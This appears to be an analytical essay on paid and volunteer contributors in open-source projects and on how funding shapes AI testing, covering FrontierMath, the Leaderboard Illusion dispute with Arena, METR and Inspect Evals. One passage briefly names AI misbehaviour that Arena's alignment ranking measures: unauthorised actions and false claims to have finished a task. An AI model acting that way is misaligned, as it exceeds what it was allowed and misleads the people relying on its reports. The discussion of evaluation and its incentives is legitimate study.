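Berdou closely observed one decision in Gstreamer, a multimedia framework related to GNOME. By early 2005, the project had split into two competing designs. Two volunteers had started one, and the other belonged to a developer who had been inactive on Gstreamer for about a year until Fluendo, a Barcelona company, hired him to work on it full time. Fluendo had six developers, most of them former Gstreamer volunteers.

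In February the two sides met at Fluendo's offices. Someone had worked on the company's design all day for months, so it was more complete and therefore easier to test. The employees told Berdou that they would not have pursued the volunteers' approach but were open to including it. After three days of talks, everyone agreed to base the next release on Fluendo's version and add some elements of the volunteers' design. That release came out in December without the volunteers' ideas, and by then one of the two volunteers had left the project.

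The volunteers attended the meeting, argued their case and won a compromise on paper. Fluendo's design may have been the better one. Choosing the more complete code is a sensible way to settle a technical argument, but it favours whoever has the most time to write code.

The employees also said that working in one office helped them get to know each other and achieve more together. They found it hard to reproduce their conversations online for volunteers, so a volunteer could miss the discussion that settled a question even after reading every public message.

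### Who reaches the core of Rust

Zhang and colleagues collected data on 250 paid Rust developers and about 3,600 volunteers up to December 2021. The 272 most active people, who made 80% of the commits, form the core. About 22% of paid developers belonged to it, compared with 6% of volunteers, but volunteers still made up 217 of its 272 members.

Paid and volunteer core developers did similar work. Their commits were about the same size, with a median of 23 changed lines, and a similar share of them were for new features. Paid developers contributed more often, with a median of 8.5 commits a month compared with 4.4 for volunteers, as one would expect if pay mainly gives developers more time to contribute. The gap may have been temporary, because it did not hold when Zhang and colleagues extended the data to June 2025. They suggest that work slowed as the language matured.

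Among peripheral developers, paid contributors and volunteers both made a median of one commit a month, but the median share of commits that added new features was 25% for paid contributors and almost zero for volunteers. Perhaps a company that sends someone for a short time usually wants something specific added.

Paid developers worked with volunteers less than they would have by chance. Zhang and colleagues counted two people as collaborating if they changed the same file within a month. They then shuffled the labels "paid" and "volunteer" among the developers 1,000 times to estimate what share of paid developers' collaboration would involve volunteers if pay made no difference. Across the shuffles, that share averaged 0.93. The actual share was 0.73 for core paid developers and 0.65 for peripheral ones. They found consistent results when they counted comments on the same pull request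 instead.

Much of the gap for core developers could come from their position in the project rather than a social divide. The expected 0.93 is close to the volunteers' share of everyone in the network, including thousands of people who made only a few changes. But core developers probably share files mostly with one another, and volunteers made up only 80% of the core, so 0.73 is modestly lower than that share. Position in the project is a weaker explanation for the gap among peripheral developers, although two employees assigned to the same feature will edit the same files even if they aren't avoiding anyone.

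### Whom companies hire

The 24 Rust volunteers who later took paid jobs contributed an average of 142 features each, compared with 11 across all Rust contributors, and 22 of them were in the core. The average includes work done both before and after hiring, so it overstates what they achieved as volunteers if they kept adding features. But their habits did not change significantly once they were paid, so companies most likely hired people who were already contributing a great deal.

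If companies hire people who already have standing, a simple comparison of paid and unpaid developers will credit pay with influence that came before it. This kind of selection probably explains only part of the pattern in Rust. Of the 55 paid core developers, at most 22 had been core volunteers before they were hired, which leaves at least 33 with no earlier unpaid period that Zhang and colleagues could identify. Some of them may have arrived through an employer and gained their position on paid time, as Mozilla's early engineers did.

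Outsiders reacted more mildly to these hires than the Debian dispute might suggest. Overall, 13% of online comments were negative, with 19% on Reddit and 12% on Hacker News. On X, 60% of comments were joyful, many of them congratulations from new colleagues. These figures are approximate because the software that sorted the comments disagreed with human readers on 17 of the 100 they checked. Many commenters may also never have contributed to Rust.

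The 48 volunteers who answered the survey are a better guide to opinion inside the project, though the sample is small. Thirty-three agreed that paid developers contribute more often, and 22 of those said this was because paid developers have more time. Twelve thought that paid developers collaborate less with volunteers, while 26 disagreed. The majority's view is compatible with the network results. In absolute terms, core paid developers collaborated far more with volunteers than with each other, because there were many more volunteers to work with.

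Zhang and colleagues describe some of the volunteers' views as prejudice, which seems a little harsh. Of the 48 volunteers, 21 believed that paid developers submit larger changes. They were wrong about core developers but slightly right about peripheral ones, among whom the median change was 15 lines for paid developers and 12 for volunteers. Another 21 gave a neutral answer, which may mean only that they did not know.

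### Whose changes get accepted

Newcomers can see differences in standing during patch review. In *Who gets a patch accepted first?* (2018), Pinto, Dias and Steinmacher compared patches (proposed changes) from employees and volunteers in company-owned projects. They looked at how often reviewers accepted and rejected the patches, how long the process took, and whether contributors had followed common advice on preparing them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the data came from an earlier study that had identified employees by an administrator flag on their GitHub accounts.

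The gaps mentioned earlier come from Pinto and colleagues, who found that volunteers had 26 times as many rejections as employees and waited an average of 11 days, compared with 2 for employees. Differences in how many patches each group submitted would not normally explain so many more rejections. In the earlier study, outsiders opened about 54% of the pull requests and employees 46%, so equal rejection rates would give volunteers only about 1.2 times as many rejections. However, Zhang and colleagues cite the figure as "up to" 26 times, which suggests it comes from the most extreme project. If outsiders made nearly all of that project's submissions, the difference in rejection rates would be much smaller.

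However, employees had submitted 92% of the dormant pull requests, the ones that took too long to process. Perhaps reviewers closed an outsider's unfinished change but left a colleague's open, expecting the colleague to return to it. If so, some of the gap in rejections reflects how reviewers dealt with unfinished work, though a volunteer would still have reason to feel badly treated. The averages for waiting time probably exclude these dormant requests, since it is hard to see how employees could otherwise have waited only two days on average.

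Employees may also write better patches for that project. They can ask a colleague whether the company wants a feature before they build it, so some bad ideas never reach review. A volunteer with equal skill would have more patches rejected because reviewers would turn down such ideas in public.

There is good evidence that familiarity helps people whether or not they are paid. In *How Developer Coreness Influences the Patch-Review Process*, Hechtl, Bock and colleagues studied 16 projects that review patches by mailing list. They scored each developer's coreness, or how central the person was in networks of people who exchanged emails or edited the same files. In most of the projects, a patch from a more central developer was more likely to be accepted at any given moment. The results were inconsistent for Buildroot, BusyBox, LLVM and OpenVPN.

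Central developers were more likely to receive feedback in 7 of the 16 projects and less likely in 4, with no clear pattern in the other 5. Reviewers in some projects may spend more time explaining things to newcomers but still accept fewer of their patches.

Hechtl and colleagues' results make it likely that a good part of the gap in company-owned projects comes from familiarity, which employees may have gained on paid time. However, the study did not compare paid with unpaid developers.

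Code quality does not fully explain reviewers' decisions. *Gender differences and bias in open source* compared the acceptance of women's and men's contributions on GitHub. Projects tended to accept women's contributions more often overall, but among outsiders whose gender was identifiable, men had the higher acceptance rate. Reviewers who do not know a contributor can apparently be swayed by visible personal characteristics. A company affiliation might influence them in a similar way, but the study did not test that.

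The 24 Rust volunteers who were hired would be a good sample for testing whether reviewers accept people's contributions more readily once they are paid, but Zhang and colleagues left the question of acceptance to future research. Until someone runs that test, the figures from company-owned projects are best read as evidence that outsiders had a much harder time getting contributions accepted, for reasons that probably included pay, familiarity and knowledge of the company's plans.

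Volunteers make some of the decisions even in projects that a company owns. In five projects owned by GitHub, Dias and colleagues found that volunteers integrated or closed more than half of the pull requests. Some volunteers may have been closing their own requests, which needs no special authority, so the figure is an upper limit on volunteers' share of the decisions.

### Part-timers and dull work

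Full-time staff can push part-timers aside by working faster, even without rejecting their contributions. In *Success at Apache*, Rich Bowen gives the hypothetical example of a volunteer who proposes a feature, starts it over a weekend and then goes back to an unrelated job. By the following Friday, a full-time developer has taken the idea in another direction, finished it and released it. The users are better off, but the volunteer learns that the contribution was not good enough, or at least not fast enough.

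Bowen was a director of the Apache Software Foundation and worked for Red Hat, which sells open-source software, so he was criticising an arrangement that paid his own salary. He thinks most of the harm is unintentional and accepts that paid work has made open-source code better and quicker to reach users. He mentions a prominent developer who complained that part-timers were stealing his glory by appearing on the list of contributors. Bowen draws on his experience and gives no measurements, but the problem he describes is easy to believe, because someone who can look at a project only once a week will find it hard to follow if it changes every day.

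Defenders of paid staff reply that paid developers do the dull work volunteers avoid. A paid KDE developer told Berdou that he and other employees would always fix bugs and refine existing work, while brand-new ideas came from outside. A Gstreamer volunteer she interviewed credited companies with making people fix the bugs that used to crash GNOME, but he feared that developers who spent eight hours a day on company tasks would have no energy left to experiment. Four volunteers in the Rust survey also said that paid developers did the boring work.

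The figures support this only in part, and both paid developers and volunteers did plenty of unglamorous work. Core Rust developers divided their time between features and repairs in much the same way whether or not they were paid, while among peripheral developers, the paid ones built more features. Dias and colleagues found that employees in GitHub's projects did more management work, such as updating documentation, while volunteers did more refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). In GNOME, volunteers made up 35 of the 56 people who worked mainly on translation, documentation and similar tasks.

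Some kinds of dull work bring more influence than others. Someone who repairs the core libraries before each release may end up as the only person who understands them, while someone who translates menus for five years learns little about them. Paid staff may well have earned their authority by doing work that nobody else wanted, which is a fair defence against the charge that companies buy influence. But Bowen's weekend contributor would still need weekday hours to earn authority the same way.

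### The Rust moderation team resigns

The entire Rust moderation team, which upheld the project's code of conduct, resigned on 22 November 2021. The members said they were acting "in protest of the Core Team placing themselves unaccountable to anyone but themselves". The Core Team was one of several teams that governed Rust.

The moderators resigned during an argument about companies' involvement. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Steve Klabnik, a prominent Core Team member, had called in September for a serious conversation about Amazon's involvement. Another member accused the Core Team of repeatedly dismissing concerns about a company that this member linked to spyware. News that Klabnik was leaving the team came around the time the moderators resigned.

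The moderators gave accountability as their reason, and an all-volunteer Core Team could have provoked the same protest, so it would be a mistake to treat this as a revolt of volunteers against paid staff. Zhang and colleagues note that corporate influence was one of the most discussed causes, and it may have made the quarrel worse. Showing that pay was behind it would require knowing who employed the Core Team's members and whether their disputed decisions had favoured those employers.

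The two problems can still make each other worse. If a company employs someone on a governing team that answers to nobody, other contributors have no good way to find out whether that person is acting for the project or for the employer, so even unfounded suspicion is hard to dispel.

### Unpaid work as a route to a job

Some contributors earn standing through unpaid work that later leads to a salary. One of Berdou's interviewees recalled that nearly everyone at Ximian, a company that grew out of GNOME, had been a young programmer whom the founders found on the project's chat channels. This arrangement suits employers, who can see years of a candidate's work before making an offer, and candidates who would have done the work anyway.

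Volunteering is an unlikely route to a paid role. The 24 volunteers hired in Rust were fewer than 1% of its volunteers over 11 years. Most of the rest made only a few changes and may never have wanted a job, so the core volunteers are a fairer comparison. Of these, 22 were hired and 217 remained volunteers, a hiring rate of about 9%. These figures include only the moves that Zhang and colleagues could identify, and they leave out anyone who used a record in Rust to get a job elsewhere.

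A job can also take a maintainer away from the project. When Apple hired the maintainer of GNOME's window manager, nobody could take over the program because its author had written it in an unusual version of the Lisp programming language. The program had no maintainer for almost six months, and then GNOME replaced it with another program.

People who can work unpaid for a long time are best placed to try this route. A student with family support or someone with an undemanding job can spend evenings and summers on a project, but a parent with two jobs mostly cannot, however able. Zhang and colleagues do not report what the 24 lived on while they were volunteers, so we cannot tell from their data how much money affected who got as far as being hired. But a company that recruits only from a project's most active volunteers will rarely find people who could not afford to do that much unpaid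 work.

Travel funding removes one of the costs of taking part. *Differences between paid and volunteer FOSS contributors* mentions that Debian paid for some developers to attend its conference and that the Linux Foundation had a grant programme for the same purpose. Google's Summer of Code, which began in 2005, went further by paying students for the work itself if they completed an open-source project with a mentor's help. Berdou gives the payment as $4,500 and counts 630 projects in 2006, up from 419 the year before. The scheme helped students who needed a summer income get started in open source, but it did not help people who were not students.

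## How funders influence what gets tested

A travel grant or a summer stipend changes who can afford to work on a project. Money can also change what those people work on, usually without direct instructions. Even a funder who never comments on a researcher's plans decides which positions to pay for, and people who want those positions plan their work accordingly.

This kind of influence is hard to detect because funders and the people they fund often already agree. Someone who worries about AI-assisted hacking may apply to a funder with the same worry and get a grant to build hacking tests. The funder has made the tests possible without changing anyone's mind. To show influence, a critic needs some reason to think the recipient would have tested something else if the same money had come on other terms.

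### Four ways money sets an agenda

Funders influence what gets tested most plainly through the jobs they pay for. Tests break and need repair, so a project with one paid maintainer will keep some tests working and let others lapse. The UK AI Security Institute makes this kind of choice when it pays contractors to maintain Inspect Evals. The best evidence of influence would come from people who change jobs. If a volunteer who wrote tests for racial bias switches to tests of hacking ability when she is hired, and returns to bias when the job ends, the salary probably changed what she worked on. If she was already writing hacking tests at weekends, the employer more likely hired her for an existing interest. The 24 Rust volunteers who took paid jobs fit this second pattern, since the kinds of task they did changed little afterwards.

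Funders also choose which proposals to invite. A call for proposals lists topics, and a researcher with a different idea has to reshape it or not apply. A commission gives the funder more control, because the funder specifies the product. Dated drafts would show whether applicants had the idea before the call came out. The later work of rejected applicants would also help show whether the call shaped their choice of topic. Those who continue with the topic cared about it anyway, while those who switch to the next call's topic were choosing topics for the money (or could not afford to do otherwise).

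Prizes and authorship reward finished work that meets a published threshold, which favours work that is easy to count. If a project offers authorship for ten accepted questions, most people will write ten short ones before they attempt one that takes a month. The instructions that organisers give to red-teamers can have a similar effect. An organiser could test the effect of a threshold by changing it halfway through the project. People's views about which risks matter are unlikely to change that same week, so a sudden shift in what they submit would be good evidence that the reward caused it.

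Funders' influence is hardest to trace when it works through applicants' expectations. A researcher who guesses that a funder would dislike a study critical of some company may never send the proposal. The guess may be wrong, but the funder will have no record of the unsent proposal. To study this, a researcher could ask applicants in confidence what they would do with the same sum and no conditions, then compare the answers with their applications. A rougher test is to compare how an organisation spends restricted and unrestricted grants. If it spends both on much the same things, the restrictions were probably not changing its plans, although it may still be choosing work that it thinks will help get its grants renewed.

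### Who pays for open testing

Large grantmakers, smaller pooled funds, governments and AI companies fund open safety and evaluation work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main example of a large grantmaker. The three 2026 grants to Epoch AI described earlier total about $26 million, 87% of it for general support.

METR has a wider mix of funders. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. Its other named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute is a donor, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR does not name Coefficient Giving as a supporter. Its list does not give amounts, so a reader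 cannot tell how many of these donors it could lose and still operate.

METR also thanks pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and donors who followed recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In a pooled fund, many people give money to a manager who chooses the recipients. This lets small donors benefit from expert advice, but there can be far more donors than people deciding where the money goes.

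The number of separate decisions matters most for unusual proposals. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of liking an odd idea. With ten funders judging independently, the chance that at least one likes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With two funders, it is 36%. If those two rely on the same adviser, it falls to 20%, however much money they have between them. An ordinary proposal that most experts would approve loses much less from having few funders. So a field with concentrated funding could look healthy, with plenty of good projects, but lack the ones that only an eccentric funder would have backed.

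The range of subjects tested can narrow in the same way. METR focuses on catastrophic risk, particularly the loss of control over AI systems, and attracts donors who share that concern. A researcher who wants to test chatbots for unfair treatment of benefit claimants would need other donors. Donors' beliefs therefore affect how much testing each risk gets, even if METR's supporters never changed its agenda. Its founders presumably believed in the risk before they set up an organisation to study it.

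The case for these funders is that much of the work would not happen without them. A public test helps every user of a model, including those who paid nothing for it, so no single user has much reason to pay. The companies under test do have a reason to pay, but accepting their money undermines the independence that outside testing is supposed to provide. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies on pay because it needs to hire people who might otherwise work there. If that is right, donations to METR mostly draw people out of industry and do little harm to other kinds of safety testing.

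In the same discussion, a commenter argued that METR might not be the best choice for individual donors in the effective altruism movement, because its Audacious Project award suggested it could raise money elsewhere. Donors who reason this way will look for topics that others neglect, which works against concentration. The case that these funders add to the field seems stronger than the case that they have narrowed it, at least for work as expensive as testing the most advanced models. The worry about narrowing is more convincing for small, unusual projects, where a few thousand dollars from another funder might have been enough.

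### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI models. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several potential funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms.

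OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 held-out problems, which it would not receive. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. OpenAI therefore had detailed access, which its competitors lacked, to a test the public would use to compare them.

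Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, OpenAI. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the announcement but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December. Epoch then updated the FrontierMath paper and announced the partnership, but did not say who owned the problems or who could read the solutions.

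Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know these details. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the issue. In its first reply there, Epoch said that it had been "contractually limited" in what it could say and should have insisted on being open with contributors. It later clarified that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch could have told them this before they wrote any problems, even if it had to withhold the company's name.

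A mathematician who knew of OpenAI's involvement might reasonably have refused to contribute, because some people are happy to write problems for a public measure of AI progress but do not want to supply a particular company with hard problems and worked solutions. Others would have taken part anyway, perhaps for a higher fee. By staying silent, Epoch took that choice away from them, regardless of what OpenAI did with the material.

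Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, and OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. There is no particular reason to disbelieve this, but a promise not to train on a test does not rule out other uses. A company could run several versions of a model on the problems and release whichever did best, or study the failures to see which areas of mathematics needed work.

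The holdout set was meant to settle such doubts, but Epoch's description led some readers to think it already existed. Forum user bruce, in *bruce's shortform*, pointed to a later correction saying it did not. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout problems it was still developing.

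A set of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model can solve a quarter of all such problems without any benefit from OpenAI's access. If Epoch compares its score on the 50 with its score on the other 250, chance will often produce a gap of several percentage points, and the gap would have to exceed about 13 points to be significant at the 95% level. An 8-point gain from OpenAI's access would probably go undetected. Epoch would also need to have split the problems at random, since otherwise one group might be harder.

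Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. These substantial changes directly address what went wrong. The ownership terms for the original problems did not change, and OpenAI later commissioned an additional, even harder set.

It is less clear that OpenAI changed what Epoch tested. The pilot funded by Friedman suggests that Epoch wanted a hard mathematics benchmark before OpenAI paid for one, which points to shared priorities. OpenAI's money did help this idea, rather than another Epoch might have had, grow to 300 problems and then to a harder sequel. Epoch also approached other funders without success. If those funders turned down FrontierMath but offered to pay for a different test, OpenAI's commission did steer Epoch's work.

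### A student project becomes a company

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before learning which models they were. Voters are unpaid but can use the models for free. The project started in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, where, by its own account, a handful of doctoral students and undergraduates worked on it day and night.

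In 2025 the LMArena team announced that it was starting a company. It said some members had graduated and wanted to keep working on the site, which users had called slow and full of bugs. The founders had not settled on a business model, but they knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to help improve their models. They promised that the leaderboard would never be biased towards or against any provider.

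Investors put in $100 million that May, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the round. The university therefore now had a financial stake in a project its students had started.

In September 2025, LMArena's *AI Evaluations* introduced a paid service that gives AI companies and other businesses analyses of how their models perform with the site's users, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. LMArena (2026) reported in January that sales had passed an annual rate of $30 million. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with, and announced another $150 million of investment at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*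 that the annual rate had reached $100 million by June. In October the company raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena supports itself by selling evaluations based on its users' unpaid votes. Its *FAQ* tells users this, and says that Arena may share their conversations with model providers after removing details that could identify them. The site had more than 3 million monthly users when it launched the paid service and more than 5 million four months later. These totals show no sign that voters left once others were making money from their work, as a theory of crowding out might predict.

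Those totals could hide the loss of some early enthusiasts, as a count of hours would have hidden the losses in Debian. But unlike Debian's contributors, most Arena visitors probably come to use expensive models for free. Voting takes them a few seconds, and they have little status to lose when someone else gets paid.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The main challenge to Arena's neutrality came in April 2025, before Arena had a paid service. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few large companies had advantages that distorted the ranking. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose AI models compete on the leaderboard, and others worked at universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They disclosed the conflict of interest and explained that the study grew out of Cohere's own experience on the leaderboard. In late 2024, Cohere had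 noticed that one of its models seemed to appear in few battles (Arena's term for paired comparisons). When it asked about this, it learned that some companies were testing several versions in private.

The team combined public and private records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43. The team found no private variants from academic groups.

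Private testing matters because a company can try many versions and publish only the one that does best. Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and takes account of the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, a lead of 50 points about 57%, and a lead of 11 points just under 52%.

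If the scores of a company's variants follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 will on average lie about 1.5σ above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.25σ. The company's gain therefore depends on σ, and the two sides disagreed about σ by a factor of about ten. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures cannot both come from one simulation, since more variants should mean a larger gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

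Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the organisers, simulates identical submissions, so that only luck in the voting separates them. The organisers' figure of 11 points implies a spread (σ) of about 5. Singh and colleagues assumed that the variants also differed in quality, and a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need a σ of about 65. The organisers objected that the researchers had picked this spread arbitrarily. That is a fair criticism of the number, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a company that submits 27 variants has presumably made them different on purpose.

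The distinction also determines whether the advantage lasts. A score inflated by luck will fall as new votes come in, as LMArena pointed out, but if voters actually prefer the chosen variant, its score will stay high. The organisers consider this a proper use of the benchmark, since it helps companies find their best models. But a company that can compare 27 versions on Arena's own voters is choosing the one that suits those voters, while a rival that submits one version has to guess what they will prefer. Those voters may reward a chatty manner or neat formatting over accuracy.

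Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice on the live site under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap at least this wide would occur by chance roughly one time in four, and the organisers were right to call it ordinary noise. The researchers were also right that a company free to keep the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

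Singh and colleagues also disagreed with the organisers about data. A company whose models appear in more battles sees more of the questions that users ask, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. The organisers replied that open models made up 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because the organisers also counted models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose makers withhold some of what went into them. Singh and colleagues estimated that 83 such models received a further 29.7%, which brings the total for all 124 open models to 38.6%, about the same as the 39.6% that OpenAI and Google received together.

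Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as judge. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the live ranking, but that figure is for models in general, and a model trained on Arena questions might gain much more on one than on the other. The data probably helps, but the experiment does not show how much a company could raise its score on the live ranking.

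Whether the rules favoured large companies depends partly on who knew about them. The organisers said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that they had helped Cohere with nine unreleased models since January 2025. They denied that the policy was unstated, pointing to a March 2024 post, published under the project's earlier name, that described working with "open-source and commercial model providers" on preview tests (LMSYS, 2024). But in the same reply they promised that a future policy would state explicitly that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear. A small university group could easily have missed this option, which Meta used 27 times.

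Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the organisers' first response on social media avoided the main issue. They had stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison replied that this policy is what lets a company test dozens of models and hide the poor scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* was later presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The NeurIPS abstract keeps the figure of 27 private variants but attributes it to "one provider" without naming Meta.

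Arena has since changed some of its rules. In 2025 it promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, but only for companies that had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, applies a "preliminary" label to every model tested anonymously before release, though it no longer specifies how many new votes are enough. Arena keeps a public list of retired models, which addresses the researchers' complaint that it had quietly dropped 205 models while officially listing 47. A company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

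Arena has not met the researchers' main demand, which was to publish every score, including those of private variants. Providers can still test several variants, receive the results in private and withdraw any they like. Arena has not published a cap on the number of variants, though the researchers suggested three at a time. It still shows new and leading models more often, but says it reweights the votes to avoid biasing the scores. Outsiders can check the public ranking code and the fraction of the votes that Arena releases.

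Fees from AI companies cannot explain the private testing that Singh and colleagues found, because Arena did not sell evaluations until months later. A more likely reason is that a ranking needs to include the most popular models, and the companies that make them can withhold early access. Now that some of those companies are also customers, Arena has more to lose by annoying them. To find out whether this affects the ranking, a researcher would need to know when each customer signed up, then compare how often its models appeared and how soon they were retired before and after that date.

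Such a check has become more important for safety. In October 2026 Arena added a ranking for alignment, which covers behaviour such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that several OpenAI models lead the preliminary version, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The order may well be accurate, but Arena sells evaluations to OpenAI while publicly ranking its models' behaviour.

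### Rules on company money

METR, Epoch AI and Arena have each published terms for dealing with the companies they test, and they draw the line in different places.

| | METR | Epoch AI, for FrontierMath | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from companies it tests | Does not accept it | Accepted a commission from OpenAI | Sells evaluations to them |
| Help in kind | Free use of models | Technical expertise | Early access to unreleased models |
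| What the company gets | A private report, and approval over the release of its non-public evidence | Ownership of the problems and most of the solutions | Analysis, samples of user feedback and private test results |
| Main safeguard | Disclosure of conflicts it cannot remove | Disclosure of sponsors and data access before contributors start | The same method for every public model, whoever pays |

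METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI company employees. Barnes earlier told donors that METR was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, nearly half of METR's money could have come from people whose salaries and shares depended on the companies it tests. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a leading AI company.

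Free access to models is harder to give up. METR has to run a model to test it, and paying the market price for large experiments would use up donations. Barnes listed free access among the ways METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives", noting that several companies provide it for general research as well as for specific evaluations. A company could in effect cut METR's research budget by ending that access.

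METR's dependence on AI companies is clearest when it tests models that outsiders cannot access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR refused fees but still had to go through an approval step, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

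Epoch's rule relies on other people to act on what Epoch discloses. A mathematician who learns that a company will own the problems can decline to write them, and a reader can give the company's score less weight. This works reasonably well when the arrangement is simple and contributors have other things to do with their time. It helps the sponsor's competitors less, because knowing that the sponsor has access to the solutions may not get them the same access.

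LMArena offers open-source teams and nonprofits flexible prices for its paid service, which may reduce the imbalance that Singh and colleagues described. Its promise to treat every public model alike is the hardest of these safeguards for outsiders to check, because only LMArena sees all the votes and customer contracts.

METR's stricter rule probably slows its hiring. Barnes called hiring the central constraint on METR's research and said that fundraising limits hiring as AI companies raise their pay. An evaluator that sold its services to those companies could probably hire faster and test more models, and some readers would value the extra tests even from a less independent group.

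## Inspect Evals: a community library maintained by contractors

Inspect Evals is a public library of AI tests that volunteers helped write and contractors maintain. It has relied on a government contract and donations instead of fees from AI companies, so it avoids Arena's conflict of interest. But it has often had too little money to review everything people submitted. In May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests, and by September they were accepting code only from people they had approved in advance.

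### From a few examples to a shared library

Inspect Evals runs on Inspect, a separate framework for testing language models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect*, the framework has features for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding longer conversations and using one model to grade another. Inspect Evals contains the tests. For a set of school maths problems, for example, the code in Inspect Evals supplies the problems, Inspect sends each one to the model and records the reply, and the code in Inspect Evals then checks whether the reply is right.

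Inspect Evals' *About the Register* also dates the library to May 2024, when it was a handful of examples for people learning to use Inspect. It grew into a joint project of AISI, the Vector Institute (a Canadian research centre) and Arcadia Impact (a London organisation that runs AI safety programmes), and officially launched that November. JJ Allaire, then on AISI's technical staff, explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, so they duplicated work and nobody reviewed anyone else's. He invited new contributions and reported that more than a dozen users had already added evaluations.

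Most contributions are ports, in which someone rewrites a published test so that anyone can run it with a single command. The original code may work only with the settings its creators used. Porting suits volunteers quite well because the research paper already defines the task and it is fairly clear when the job is finished.

### Five weeks with a project manager

Arcadia Impact periodically organised volunteers into cohorts to port tests together. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts of 5 to 10 engineers under one technical project manager. After an introductory week, each volunteer wrote a plan covering what the test would include, how it would score answers and how to check that it worked. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any coding began, and later reviewed a draft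 of the code. Each volunteer then submitted a final pull request with a report of the results.

The manager reviews one plan and one draft from each volunteer, which adds up to 10 to 20 reviews per cohort before anyone looks at the final code. That is a lot of staff time to spend on unpaid work, but a misunderstanding is easier to correct in a plan than in finished software.

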